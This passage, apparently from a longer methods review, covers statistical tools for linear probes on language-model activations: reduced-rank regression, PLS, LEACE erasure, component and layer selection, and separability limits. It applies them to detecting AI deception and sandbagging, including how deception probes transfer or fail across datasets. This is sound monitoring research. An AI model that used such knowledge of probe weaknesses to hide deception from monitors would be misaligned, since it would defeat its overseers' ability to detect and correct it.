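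This works because the least-squares residuals are orthogonal to anything linear in $X$. Writing $\hat Y = XB_{\text{LS}}$, the squared error therefore splits into two parts:

$$\|Y - XB\|_F^2 = \|Y - \hat Y\|_F^2 + \|\hat Y - XB\|_F^2.$$

The first part doesn't depend on $B$. The second is smallest when $XB$ is the best rank-$r$ approximation to $\hat Y$, which PCA supplies.

In the third step, each shared direction is a weighted sum of the separately fitted probe directions, so reduced-rank regression can't find a direction outside their span.

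### The ridge version

When there are more coordinates than texts, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and least squares can usually fit any set of labels perfectly. The predictions in the second step then equal the labels, so PCA on them shows how the labels correlate with one another but nothing about the activations.

A ridge penalty prevents this. Adding $\lambda\|B\|_F^2$ to the average squared error per text replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$:

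$$B_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}C, \qquad V_r = \text{leading eigenvectors of } C^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}C.$$

The remaining step is unchanged. For the 231 role-play replies, the algebraic identity $B_\lambda = X^\top(XX^\top + n\lambda I)^{-1}Y$ reduces the matrix to be inverted from 4,096 × 4,096 to 231 × 231.

Wu and Pillow used recordings from a primate's visual cortex to predict the activity of 37 neurons in one area from that of 111 in another. Prediction was best at rank four without a ridge penalty and at rank seven with one. The best rank therefore depends on the regularization as well as the data, and it isn't the number of concepts a model represents.

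### An example with two labels

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and two uncorrelated labels each have variance 1. The first feature has a covariance of 5 with the first label, the second feature has a covariance of 0.8 with the second label, and the other covariances are zero.

PLS compares covariances, and 5 is greater than 0.8, so its first component is the first feature. That feature's correlation with the first label is only $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$, so the component explains 25% of that label's variance and none of the second's.

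Reduced-rank regression compares explained variance. The least-squares coefficients are 5/100 = 0.05 and 0.8/1 = 0.8, so the predictions have variances of 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 and 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. Rank-one regression therefore keeps the second feature and explains 64% of the second label's variance. With two components or a rank of two, the two methods fit the labels equally well.

A shortcut is to fit the probes separately, stack their weights in a matrix and take its leading singular vector. This has the opposite bias to PLS. It favors low-variance features, because they need larger weights. If the first covariance were 9 instead of 5, the first feature would explain 81% of its label's variance. Reduced-rank regression would then keep the first feature, but the shortcut would still choose the second, because its coefficient is 0.8 and the first feature's is 0.09.

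Increasing the ridge penalty moves reduced-rank regression towards PLS. In the original example, the solution switches from the second feature to the first when $\lambda$ passes about 1.6. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the rank-one direction approaches the first PLS weight vector, just as a heavily penalised discriminant approaches the mean difference.

Published formulas for the ridge version differ slightly. Wu and Pillow take the principal components of the ridge predictions, which are the eigenvectors of $B_\lambda^\top\Sigma B_\lambda$. Exactly minimising the penalised error they start from requires the eigenvectors of $B_\lambda^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)B_\lambda$ instead. In this example, the two formulas choose different features when $\lambda$ is between about 0.6 and 1.6.

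Rescaling the labels changes the result of unpenalised reduced-rank regression, although rescaling the activations doesn't. A harmfulness grade from 0 to 100 would dominate a 0/1 deception label. Rare labels also count for little, because their variance is small. Dividing each label by its standard deviation fixes both problems. Wu and Pillow describe a version for labels with unequal or correlated noise, which weights prediction errors by the inverse of the noise covariance.

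### Canonical correlation and several classes

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that correlate as strongly as possible. Like PLS and reduced-rank regression, it uses the leading singular vectors of a matrix built from $C$. The methods differ in what they whiten first ($\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance of the labels):

| Method | Matrix | Depends on the scale of activations | Depends on the scale of labels |
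|---|---|---|---|
| PLS, first component | $C$ | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced-rank regression | $\Sigma^{-1/2}C$ | No | Yes |
| Canonical correlation | $\Sigma^{-1/2}C\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$ | No | No |

In the two-label example the labels are already white, so canonical correlation and reduced-rank regression agree.

Canonical correlation analysis and reduced-rank regression can rank directions very differently when labels are nearly duplicates. Suppose two people grade harmfulness, and their grades each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The labels have variance 1.95 along the direction where the graders agree and 0.05 along the direction where they disagree. If activations explain 50% of the variance in the agreement and 64% in the disagreement, canonical correlation analysis ranks the disagreement first because it compares these percentages. Reduced-rank regression compares the amounts of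 variance explained, 0.975 and 0.032, so it ranks the agreement first, which is almost certainly what the researcher wants.

Canonical correlation is also unreliable when variables outnumber samples, because the correlations it finds in the training data don't hold up on new data. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (Wu, Rousseau and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recasting the problem as a reduced-rank regression and assuming that only a few coordinates matter. That assumption is doubtful for activations, where a concept may be spread over many coordinates.

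The same framework covers several classes, such as honest, evasive and lying replies. If each class has its own 0/1 column, canonical correlation gives the multi-class discriminant, which finds the directions where the class means vary most relative to the variation within classes. With $g$ classes, it finds at most $g - 1$ such directions. Reduced-rank regression gives the same directions if the classes are equally common, or if we first divide each column by the square root of its class's share of the examples.

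### Uses on language models

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) apply ridge reduced-rank regression to language-model activations, using brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching a film as labels. They find the shared directions, project the activations onto them and fit a new ridge regression on the projections. In one dataset, about 20 dimensions on average were enough to reach 99% of the best performance, whereas PCA generally needed hundreds.

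Directions fitted to some participants also worked for a participant left out of the fit. They transferred less well between datasets, though still better than PCA directions. In both cases, Paris and Finn reused only the subspace and refitted the final regression on the new recordings.

Their subspace also predicted how loud the speech was, although the language models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn conclude that the directions probably track linguistic features that vary with loudness.

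Nobody seems to have published a reduced-rank regression of safety labels on activations. Such a regression would also have fewer outputs to predict than the brain study, which has many recording sites. With four safety labels, it could find at most four directions, however many the model uses.

Rank-constrained probes are closely related to reduced-rank regression. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) factors a classifier's weights as $W = AB$, where $A$ maps the activation to $r$ numbers and $B$ maps those to class scores, and uses these probes to compare transformers with state-space models. At equal ranks, the probes recovered facts such as a person's occupation about equally well from both, although the variance of the transformers' activations was far more concentrated in one direction.

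These probes classify the possible answers for one relation at a time, rather than predicting several concepts. Their factors also aren't unique, because multiplying $A$ by any invertible matrix and $B$ by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the subspace is meaningful, so a researcher shouldn't interpret individual columns of $A$.

*Before the Choice* (2026) uses another low-rank probe on a Gemma model. It scores each candidate answer as $h^\top UV^\top e$, where $e$ is the model's input embedding of the candidate's name. In follow-up tests, the probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. If such a probe fails, the cause may therefore be poor representations of the labels rather than missing information in the activations.

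### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Researchers also remove a concept from activations to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent: all class means are equal, the cross-covariance between the activations and the labels is zero, and no linear probe achieves a lower loss than a constant guess. The last condition covers every convex loss, including those used in least squares and logistic regression.

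LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that meets these conditions while changing the activations as little as possible in mean square. For a 0/1 label, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar h)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the earlier two-feature example, with mean difference (2, 1) and discriminant (1, 8), LEACE changes the activations by a mean square of 2.25. Projecting out the mean difference also equalises the class means, but it changes the activations by a mean square of 4.5. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing a concept by steering is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are centred and already white.

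The guarantee doesn't cover AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the class means are equal. For example, if honest replies all score 0, while 90% of deceptive replies score 1 and 10% score −9, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. The same paper describes SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that also preserves the activations' covariance with a second label. This could help erase topic while keeping deception.

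### Comparing five subspaces

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways to find a concept's subspace: the weights of a logistic probe, the discriminant, the span of the class means (centroids), the cross-covariance and LEACE. They used four measures:

- **Retention** is a probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, which should be high.
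- **Leakage** is a probe's accuracy on the concept outside the subspace, which should be low.
- **Purity** is the error rate for a different concept inside the subspace, which should be high.
- **Interference** is the error rate for that other concept outside the subspace, which should be low.

They split the data three ways, using one part to find the subspace, another to train the probes and the last to test them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data to find the subspace and train the probes. With that setup, LEACE has zero leakage by construction, so the result doesn't show how much leakage there would be on new texts.

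Their first test used BERT, an older language model, on short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The results, in percent, were:

| Subspace | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
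| Centroids | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Cross-covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Both the logistic direction and the LEACE direction classify gender with 99.3% accuracy. But a new probe still reaches 98.7% accuracy after the logistic direction is removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that different subspaces can hold the same concept, so claims about a concept's geometry may depend on the method used to find the concept.

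The two-feature example shows why this happens. Removing the discriminant direction, which is the best detector, leaves the class means apart, and the remaining direction still has an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the mean difference instead leaves an AUROC of 0.5. So a signal that remains after projecting out a probe's direction doesn't show that the concept needs several directions.

Naowarat and colleagues rate LEACE the best of the five methods overall, but its results largely follow from its formula. LEACE detects a concept along the discriminant directions, so it matches the discriminant on retention and purity. It removes the concept along the cross-covariance directions, so it matches the cross-covariance method on leakage and interference. A researcher can get the same behaviour by using the discriminant to detect a concept and the cross-covariance to erase it. The comparison did not include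 reduced-rank regression, whose directions at full rank span the same subspace as the discriminant's.

Their second test used HuBERT, a speech model, and erasure generalised poorly. After LEACE, a probe still identified speech sounds with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common one. It identified speakers with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the same baseline. The researchers had found the subspace using different speakers from those in the test. When they used the same speakers for both, leakage fell to chance.

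Using 1,172 speakers instead of 40 reduced leakage to 39.7% with a 40-dimensional subspace. Expanding the subspace to 700 of the 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 3.7%, but the larger subspace also contained most of the information about speech sounds. New kinds of deception may pose the same problem as new speakers, since fitting a subspace to four scenarios doesn't ensure that it covers a fifth.

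Subspaces for different concepts can also overlap, which a probe's accuracy on one concept doesn't show. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studies 51 concepts involved in addition, and checks what each concept's subspace shares with the others and what remains in the activations outside that subspace.

### Dividing a layer among correlated concepts

When concepts are correlated, separate probes for each one all pick up the signal the concepts share. Suppose a layer encodes only harmfulness, and refusal has a correlation of 0.6 with harmfulness. A probe for refusal would then explain 36% of the variance in refusal, even though the layer contains nothing specific to it.

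Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use PLS to divide the credit. Instead of asking how well activations predict each concept, they ask how much of a layer's variance each concept explains. The method works as follows:

1. Standardise the activations, the concept labels and the model's target outcome, such as a diagnosis.
2. Run PLS between the activations and all the labels together. Stop when a new component explains less than 1% of the squared cross-covariance.
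3. For each component, rank the labels by their squared PLS weights.
4. Regress the component's activation score on the labels one at a time, in that order. Credit each label with the extra variance it explains.
5. Add up the credits across components and report what remains as unexplained.

In the harmfulness example, harmfulness has the larger PLS weight, so it enters first and receives all the credit. If refusal entered first, it would receive 36%. The data can't determine which label the shared variance belongs to, so giving it to the strongest label is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. If the label for the true cause is noisy, a cleaner label for something correlated with that cause could receive the credit instead.

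They tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on synthetic images, where they could compute each concept's true share by intervening on the process that generated the images. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no effect on the images, but many of these correlated with concepts that did. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images. The error runs from 0 for perfect recovery to 1 for complete disagreement:

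| Layer | ICON | Best of seven baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output (one number) | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The baselines included linear probes, two methods based on concept directions and four standard measures of variable importance. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer is a share of variance, which ICON estimates directly and a probe's accuracy does not.

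An experiment with a skin-cancer classifier illustrates false positives more concretely. The network's training images had no microscope-lens artifacts, so it couldn't have learned to rely on them. Rane and colleagues added the artifact to melanoma images in the data used to examine the network. As the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the artifact reached 12% of the total across all concepts, while ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained on images with the artifact, ICON's score at the output rose to as much as 43%.

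On a network that predicts age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, followed by sex. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and almost none to employment status or sex. Two independent checks found no evidence that the predictions depended on sex beyond its relation to age. Only one of these checks was possible for employment status, and it found no evidence of such dependence either.

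All of these tests used networks for images or brain scans, so ICON's accuracy on language models is unknown. Its error in the simulation levelled off at about 250 examples, which is a feasible size for a safety dataset. But each example needs labels for all the concepts, and topic and style would probably leave much of the variance in a language model's activations unexplained.

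## Choosing the number of components and the layer

Every method requires choosing a layer to take activations from, and principal component regression, PLS and reduced-rank regression also require choosing the number of components. These choices can matter as much as the choice of method. In the two-feature example, PLS reaches an AUROC of 0.81 with one component and 0.94 with two.

### Rules for the number of components

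The simplest rule is to keep enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. That share measures how well the components reproduce the activations and doesn't depend on the labels. In the two-feature example, the first component explains 92% of the variance, so a researcher following the rule would keep only that component and get an AUROC of 0.77 instead of 0.94.

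Cross-validation uses the labels to choose the number of components. The researcher splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits models with one, two, three and more components on nine of them, and measures each model's error on the tenth. The researcher repeats this with each part held out in turn, then chooses the number of components with the lowest average error. But the minimum of the error curve is often hard to locate precisely. In *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (2010), the test error on many moderate-sized datasets fell sharply and then levelled off, so a few extra components did little harm. In another setting, it rose steeply after the minimum.

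The one-standard-error rule handles flat error curves by taking the smallest number of components whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. Suppose the errors for one to five components are 0.30, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.20, with a standard error of 0.02 at the minimum. Four components give the lowest error, but three give an error below the cutoff of 0.21, so the rule gives three. In a comparison of three methods in *Principal Balances of Compositional Data for Regression and Classification* (2022), the rule cut the number of components from 11 to 6, from 17 to 8 and from 3 to 2. *Variable selection with genetic algorithms using repeated cross-validation of PLS regression models* (2017) describes both rules and adds that the chosen model still needs validating, because the same errors were used to choose it.

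A significance test takes the components in order and checks whether each one predicts anything that the earlier ones missed. The four rules therefore address different questions:

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Share of variance | How many components reproduce most of the activations? |
| Lowest cross-validated error | How many predict the label best with this much data? |
| One standard error | What is the smallest number that predicts about as well as the best? |
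| Significance test | Is there evidence that the next component adds anything? |

### Testing one component at a time

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose a test for PLS components that is cheap enough to run routinely:

1. Divide the texts at random into two halves.
2. Fit one PLS component on the first half and use it to predict the labels in the second.
3. Compute the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual labels, and convert it to $z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r)$, whose distribution is closer to normal.
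4. Repeat with new random halves, typically 50 times, and test whether the average $z$ differs from zero.
5. If it does, remove the component from the activations and labels by deflation and test the next one. Stop at the first component that fails.

The statistic in the fourth step is

$$t = \frac{\bar z}{S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}}},$$

where $J$ is the number of splits, $S$ is the standard deviation of the $z$ values, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the training and held-out halves. An ordinary t-test would have only $1/J$ under the root, as if the 50 splits were 50 separate experiments. In fact they reuse the same texts. With equal halves the correction raises the root from 0.14 to 1.01, which makes $t$ about seven times smaller. It is badly needed: in two simulated settings with no signal, the uncorrected test reported one about 40% of the time, at a nominal rate of 5%.

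The corrected test is still an approximation. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend it only for data with at least 25 rows and a stable rank of at least 3. The stable rank is one divided by the first principal component's share of the variance in the standardised activations, so the condition is that no component explains more than a third. When one direction dominates, every half of the data gives almost the same PLS direction, apart from its sign, and the statistic no longer follows a t distribution. One set of near-infrared spectra had a stable rank of 1.014 because its first component explained 98.6% of the variance. Standardising may make activations with a few very large coordinates less extreme, but the check takes one matrix decomposition and is worth running. Even on data that pass it, the approximation is reliable only at the 5% and 10% significance levels.

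An exact permutation version of the test is available for data that fail the check. The researcher fixes the random halves, shuffles the labels, applies the same shuffle in every split and recomputes the average $z$. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled averages at least as large as the real one, all divided by $B + 1$. This version doesn't assume a normal distribution or require a minimum sample size, but the rows must be independent. Many deception datasets contain an honest and a deceptive reply to the same scenario, and those two rows are not independent. A natural adaptation would be to keep each pair in one half and swap labels only within pairs, although the paper doesn't test one.

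Stopping at the first failed test removes the need to correct for multiple testing. The procedure can keep pure-noise components only if the first of them passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid test at the 5% level. However, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove this guarantee only for a simpler procedure, which fits all the components on one half of the data and tests them in order on the other. The evidence for the version with repeated splits comes from simulations. In the worst of four simulated designs, it continued one step past a single planted signal in 4.9% of runs. The permutation version is exact only for the first component, because deflating with all the data lets the held-out half influence the inputs to later tests.

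The usual alternative in chemometrics is to rerun the whole cross-validation on shuffled labels. In two simulated settings, the corrected t-test found a real signal slightly more often:

| Rows | Corrected t-test | Shuffled cross-validation | Speed advantage of the t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 81% | 73% | about 82 times |
| 500 (weaker signal) | 72% | 69% | about 61 times |

The exact version takes longer to run than the t-test, but the relative difference shrinks as columns are added. With 200 rows, it took 6.4 times as long at 300 columns, 2.5 times at 1,200 and about 1.15 times at 20,000. Activations with 4,096 coordinates fall between the last two sizes, so there is little reason to use the approximation for a first component.

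It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to safety probes, because Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not test linear probes on the activations of deep models. Their data were mainly spectra and word vectors that don't change with context. They did apply both tests to a ridge probe and to supervised PCA, which runs PCA on only the columns most correlated with the label. The exact test kept its 5% false-positive rate for both methods, while the corrected t-test became too cautious, with false-positive rates as low as 1%, and lost power.

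### When the rules disagree

In one of their examples, extra components were highly significant but barely improved prediction. The data were 13,365 English words, each with a 300-dimensional vector and a human rating of how pleasant the word is. With two, three and four PLS components, the cross-validated share of variance explained was 0.601, 0.619 and 0.625. These gains are small, so a rule that favours small models stops at two. The component test gave p-values of about $10^{-24}$ for the third component and $10^{-11}$ for the fourth. The single-split version, run once, kept all five components tested.

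Both results are right. On the held-out half, the five components had correlations of 0.741, 0.341, 0.205, 0.108 and 0.057 with whatever the earlier ones had left unexplained. With 6,683 held-out words, even the fifth correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance, but that component is nearly useless because it explains only about 0.3% of the remaining variance.

The test would keep a different number of components on a deception dataset. Holding out half of the 231 role-play replies leaves 115 rows, and a correlation over 115 rows has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. If the five correlations were the same, the test would stop after three components. In practice it might stop sooner, since directions fitted on so few rows would be noisier. The number of significant components therefore depends on the amount of data. Cross-validated error is the better guide for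 a detector. The test is more useful for deciding whether a small dataset contains any signal at all, which depends only on whether the first component is significant.

### A second component need not be a second concept

PLS can need several components to find one direction, as the two-feature example showed. The number depends on how the activations vary. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built labels from a single direction plus noise and chose the number of components with the one-standard-error rule. The rule usually gave two components when the measurements were uncorrelated, and five or six on real word vectors, whose coordinates are correlated. The extra components improved prediction on held-out data by adjusting the weights on the one direction that mattered.

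The number of components can also be too low. When the label was a weighted sum of two or three planted directions, PLS recovered one combination of them (cosine 0.86 to 0.98) and almost nothing of the rest (0.02 to 0.12). A single label contains only the sum, so adding components could not separate its parts. A researcher who wants to distinguish fabrication from concealment needs a label for each.

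In the word data, one of the later directions contrasted technical words such as "industrial" and "storage" with emotional ones such as "blessings" and "compassion". Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's interpretation is that the leading direction rates emotionally charged words too high and technical words too low, and the later direction corrects for this. A second component for deception might likewise correct for long or formal replies.

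### Rotating components

Researchers sometimes rotate a set of components to make them easier to interpret. Varimax, the most common method, looks for axes on which a few items have large values and the rest have small ones. Rotation leaves the predictions unchanged, as it does with the factors of a rank-constrained probe, because the regression coefficients adjust to compensate.

A test of the whole set of components remains valid after rotation, but the tests of individual components do not apply to the rotated axes. Each of those tests measured what one component adds to the ones before it, and rotated axes have no such order. For example, suppose two uncorrelated scores have equal variance, and the first has a correlation of 0.6 with the label while the second has none. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two axes that each have a correlation of about 0.42 with the label. Both axes look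 meaningful, although half the variance of each comes from the score that is uncorrelated with the label.

A simulation with two planted directions shows the same danger. After rotation, the second axis significantly predicted the label in 80 to 100% of runs, depending on the setting, but its average cosine with the second planted direction was only 0.04 to 0.29.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rotate towards axes that a short list of words can describe, and they warn that the method makes sense only when the individual features are readable. The coordinates of a residual stream usually aren't readable, which is a further obstacle to using the method on activations.

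### Which components to keep

These rules all take components in a fixed order and decide where to stop. Yoo and Skapars ignored this order and asked which principal components let a deception probe work on new data. They trained probes on layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the role-play replies, and tested them on the two insider trading sets and the sandbagging set. They standardised the activations and kept the first 100 principal components of the role-play data as candidates.

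They then searched greedily, starting with no components and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the AUROC on the target data. They stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data. On average, the search selected 15 components for the insider trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
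|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The confirmation set is less informative, because the ordinary role-play probe already reached 0.874 there.

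Yoo and Skapars present the greedy result as an upper bound. The search is not a method for building a monitor, because it uses labels from the dataset the probe is meant to handle. They scored each search on target examples held out from it, which limits the advantage of trying more than a thousand combinations. The result shows that the role-play data contain enough information to fit a good probe for the other scenarios, provided the fit is restricted to the right dozen or so directions.

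Simple rankings did not find those directions. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked only on the confirmation set. Taking those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than using every coordinate. Ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the target data even scored below chance on sandbagging. This is probably because some components separate the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, so weights learned on role-play push the scores the wrong way. A component is useful for transfer only if it relates to deception in the same way in both datasets, which can't be checked using the source data alone.

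The third approach used no target labels. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-play replies with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would generalise, from 1 to 10. No component was rated above 6, and they kept the 19 that were rated 6 in two runs. A probe on these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy one on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. A probe on the 81 rejected components did worse than the probe on the 19 in all three tests.

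The evidence comes from one model, one source dataset and two informative targets with very different results. Layer 15 came from earlier work by Ying and colleagues, where it had the highest AUROC across domains, so it was not a neutral choice either. Still, reading the extreme examples of each component takes little effort, and a component that obviously tracks a feature of the role-play prompts is a good candidate for removal.

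### Counting directions by removing them

Another way to estimate how many directions a concept occupies is to extend the repeated removal that Ying and colleagues used. This procedure, usually called iterative nullspace projection, projects out one probe's direction after another and counts the removals needed before a new probe does no better than chance.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied iterative nullspace projection to deception. They had six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes on the last token's activation to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Probe accuracy fell to chance after they removed about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in a 14-billion Qwen model and a 7-billion DeepSeek model. They conclude that many linear directions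 encode deception, and that larger models have more of them.

The counts do not support that conclusion, because the count can change when the information does not, as Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. In their example, a signal $S$ and independent noise $N$ each have variance 1, the label is the sign of $S$, and the activation is $(S + aN,\ N)$. Subtracting $a$ times the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$ exactly, so one direction is enough for any $a$.

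- With $a = 0$, the best probe is $(1, 0)$. Removing it leaves only noise, and the count is one.
- With $a = 1$, the best probe points along $(1, -1)$, as in the earlier shared-noise example. Removing it leaves the sum of the coordinates, $S + 2N$, which still explains about 13% of the label's variance. The count is two.

LEACE would erase the label in one step in both cases, because it subtracts along the mean difference instead of along the probe. In a larger, eight-dimensional example where two directions contained all the information about the target, repeated removal gave a count of two in the original coordinates. It gave eight, the size of the whole space, in every mixed version that Jin and colleagues tried. Larger language models have wider activations, so part of the growth from 20 to 100 may come from the added width.

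Sampling error inflates the count further. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 independent coordinates and 256 examples, the fitted mean difference had a cosine of only 0.24 with the true one. Projecting out the fitted difference leaves 97% of the true difference in place, where a probe trained on fresh texts can find it. Erasing one direction may therefore take many removals.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) tested probes for two simple properties in two small models: parity (whether a count is odd or even) and bracket matching. The probes still worked after the removal of 140 to 256 directions on average, and some runs reached the limit of 256 before a probe failed. Removing that many directions does damage in itself. In a model with 768 coordinates, deleting 256 random directions produced a relative drop of 42% on the bracket task, compared with 92% for the probes' directions. An experimenter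 who removes this many directions therefore needs to compare against random directions before attributing a change in behaviour to the concept.

Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that their explicit instructions to argue for wrong answers strongly shaped the results, so the deception counts may also include directions that track the instructions rather than deception.

### Choosing a layer

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and the choice of layer is a fitted setting, like the number of components. Most researchers take the layer with the best validation score, which for Boxo and colleagues was consistently about two thirds of the way through the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead uses the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most in a single step. The concept appears most abruptly at that layer, but a probe may read it better at another. Layer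 numbers also don't transfer between models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), layer 24 is 86% of the way through one model and 71% of the way through another.

The direction itself changes with depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed mean differences at every layer for 17 concepts, including deception, in 29 models. For each concept he measured how well the classes separated at each layer, divided the layers into regions around the peaks, and compared the direction at the start of a region with the direction at its end. Across 493 combinations of model and concept, the average cosine was 0.285, and 15% were below 0.1. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer had an average cosine of 0.970, so noise explains little of the change. (He measured that baseline at the peak, where estimates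 are most precise, and the true baseline for early layers is probably lower.)

A direction can rotate between layers without the model abandoning the old one, because the residual stream is a running total that later layers add to. If the class difference is (1, 0) at one layer and later layers add (0, 3), the new difference is (1, 3). Its cosine with the old one is 0.32, although the original shift is still there in full. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that an early probe would fail at later layers, but it does mean that a direction should be refitted at each layer where it will be used. Averaging directions across layers is also risky. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares two directions within each layer and then averages the cosines, because averaging nearly orthogonal vectors first would destroy the relationship.

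Based on this pattern, Henry proposed using the first layer after a region ends, when the direction has settled. He tested the rule by removing the direction either at that layer or at the peak, then comparing how much class separation survived at the final layer. Removal at the later layer reduced separation more in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But that layer outperformed other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, no better than chance. The advantage came from removing the direction later, and some of it is an effect of the measurement, since later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the signal.

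A concept does not always have a single best layer. In 380 of the 493 cases, the separation peaked at more than one layer. The results for deception call for extra caution because its text pairs were rated valid in only about 63% of human ratings. Many of the negative texts expressed the opposite of deception instead of just lacking it.

Without a reliable theoretical rule, it is practical to try several layers and keep the one that does best on validation data. With 32 layers and up to ten components, this means comparing 320 models, and the highest score will overstate how well that model performs. The layer and the number of components therefore have to be chosen together using only the training data, with nested cross-validation or an untouched test set for the final score. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki show that selecting on all the data can produce false positives. They selected the most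 promising 10% of columns once, using all the rows, and only then ran cross-validation and shuffled the labels. On datasets that contained no signal, the test gave false positives 99.6% of the time in one setting and 92% in another.

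## Chance fits when dimensions outnumber examples

When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, a probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels mean nothing. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the concept. Held-out scores are far more trustworthy, but they also rise above chance when a researcher tries many layers and reports the best one.

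### Why almost any labels can be separated

Suppose we replace the labels on the 231 role-play replies with coin flips. A probe has 4,096 weights and only 231 equations to satisfy, $w \cdot h_i = y_i$. If the activations are linearly independent, $w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ solves all of them, so the probe reproduces every coin flip exactly.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings remain separable as the number of examples grows. His theorem applies to points in general position, which *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines as every set of at most $d$ points being linearly independent. Let $N(n, d)$ be the number of labellings of $n$ such points that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The proof, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) presents it, adds one point at a time:

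1. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way.
2. It extends in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side.
3. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $N(n, d-1)$ labellings.

Therefore $N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d-1)$, and the solution is

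$$N(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The separable fraction of the $2^n$ labellings is 1 when $n \le d$ and exactly one half when $n = 2d$. An intercept adds one dimension, so for an ordinary probe the sum runs to $d$. For example, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of four points in a plane.

In high dimensions, the fraction of labellings that are separable falls abruptly around the point where half are separable. With 4,096 coordinates and an intercept, about 98% of labellings are separable at 8,000 examples and about 1% at 8,400. Most deception datasets have a few hundred rows, far below this range.

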